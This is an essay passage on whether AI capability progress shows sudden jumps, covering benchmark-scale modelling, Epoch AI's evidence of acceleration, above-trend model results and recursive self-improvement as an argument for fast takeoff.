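If a few changes matter so much, progress in what models can do might be expected to show sudden jumps. To check this, researchers need to compare models over many years, but most tests soon become too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved the problem by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, on a single scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

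score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns the result into a score between 0% and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A large α means that the tasks are all about equally hard, so scores rise steeply once models reach that level.

The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.67. Their progress was fairly linear, although the method does not assume this. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has an estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65. Several models fall between them: Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 in June 2024, an updated version at 1.97 that October, then OpenAI's o1 at 2.28 and o3 at 2.51. Without these intermediate models, the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 might look like a leap. They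 are comparable to the extinct species between chimpanzees and humans, except that we have the models' test scores.

The formula also shows why a single benchmark can be misleading. For example, the best model might score 1% on a new test and another model 70% eight months later.

For a score to go from 1% to 70%, α(*C* − *D*) has to rise by about 5.4. At 0.55 units a year, *C* rises by about 0.37 in eight months. Steady progress could therefore produce the whole increase on a benchmark with an α of about 15. On a benchmark with an α of 1, the same progress would raise the score from 1% to only about 1.4%. Without knowing α, we can't tell from the first and last scores whether capability jumped.

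Intermediate scores would help distinguish a rapid rise from a discontinuity. If successive models had scored 5%, 20% and 45%, the rise would have been rapid but not a discontinuity. If every model had stayed near zero until one reached 70%, that would be a jump on this test. It would still need confirming on other tests, because developers might simply have begun to work on that kind of problem.

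Broader measures do show that progress has sped up. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI fitted different curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to models trained to reason. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change on its own index to April 2024. The best score on that index grew almost twice as fast in the two years up to the analysis as in the two years before that.

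That is a change in the slope of the trend without a sudden jump. The rate of progress nearly doubled, which coincided with one new approach to training, but no single model was far ahead of all the others.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is closer to a real jump. Anthropic's leading models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on the company's own capability index, according to a discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post about Mythos Preview. That model scored 5.8 points above the trend, which put it about five months ahead. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was 1.0 point above the trend, which is within the margin of error. Opus 4.7 was the less capable of the two, so its score does not show that the jump was an illusion. But a five-month lead is modest compared with the gap between apes and people.

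How large any such jump looks depends on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no equivalent of degrees Celsius, where one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. Ho and colleagues, for example, found that capability on their scale is closely related to the logarithm of a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4 on their scale, but by their formula its time horizon is 48 times as long.

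The same problem affects the comparison with chimpanzees. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but the ratio for Moon landings is infinite because chimpanzees have made none. The second step of the argument is true on many measures, but no measure gives the single correct size of the jump that the third step has to explain.

### Feedback that evolution did not have

The main reason to expect a fast takeoff, ahead of the comparison with chimpanzees, is that AI systems can help to design better AI systems, whereas our ancestors could not redesign their own brains. Yudkowsky uses evolution mainly to estimate how hard each improvement is. In his argument, progress accelerates because a system that has improved itself can make the next improvement sooner. Pope, who rejects the evolutionary argument, agrees that a fast takeoff could happen in this way, and thinks it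 could also happen if AI systems gathered new training data for themselves. He expects either kind of takeoff to be less abrupt than the start of human culture and easier to study in advance.

How abrupt the feedback would be depends partly on whether better algorithms need more compute. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), economists usually assume that capability equals the quality of algorithms multiplied by training compute. Under that assumption, if AI researchers made algorithms 100 times better overnight, capability would also rise 100-fold overnight. But algorithmic progress has so far mostly helped large training runs. In an extreme alternative model, better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough compute to use them. If the available compute could support only a tenfold improvement, the rest would have to wait for new data centres.
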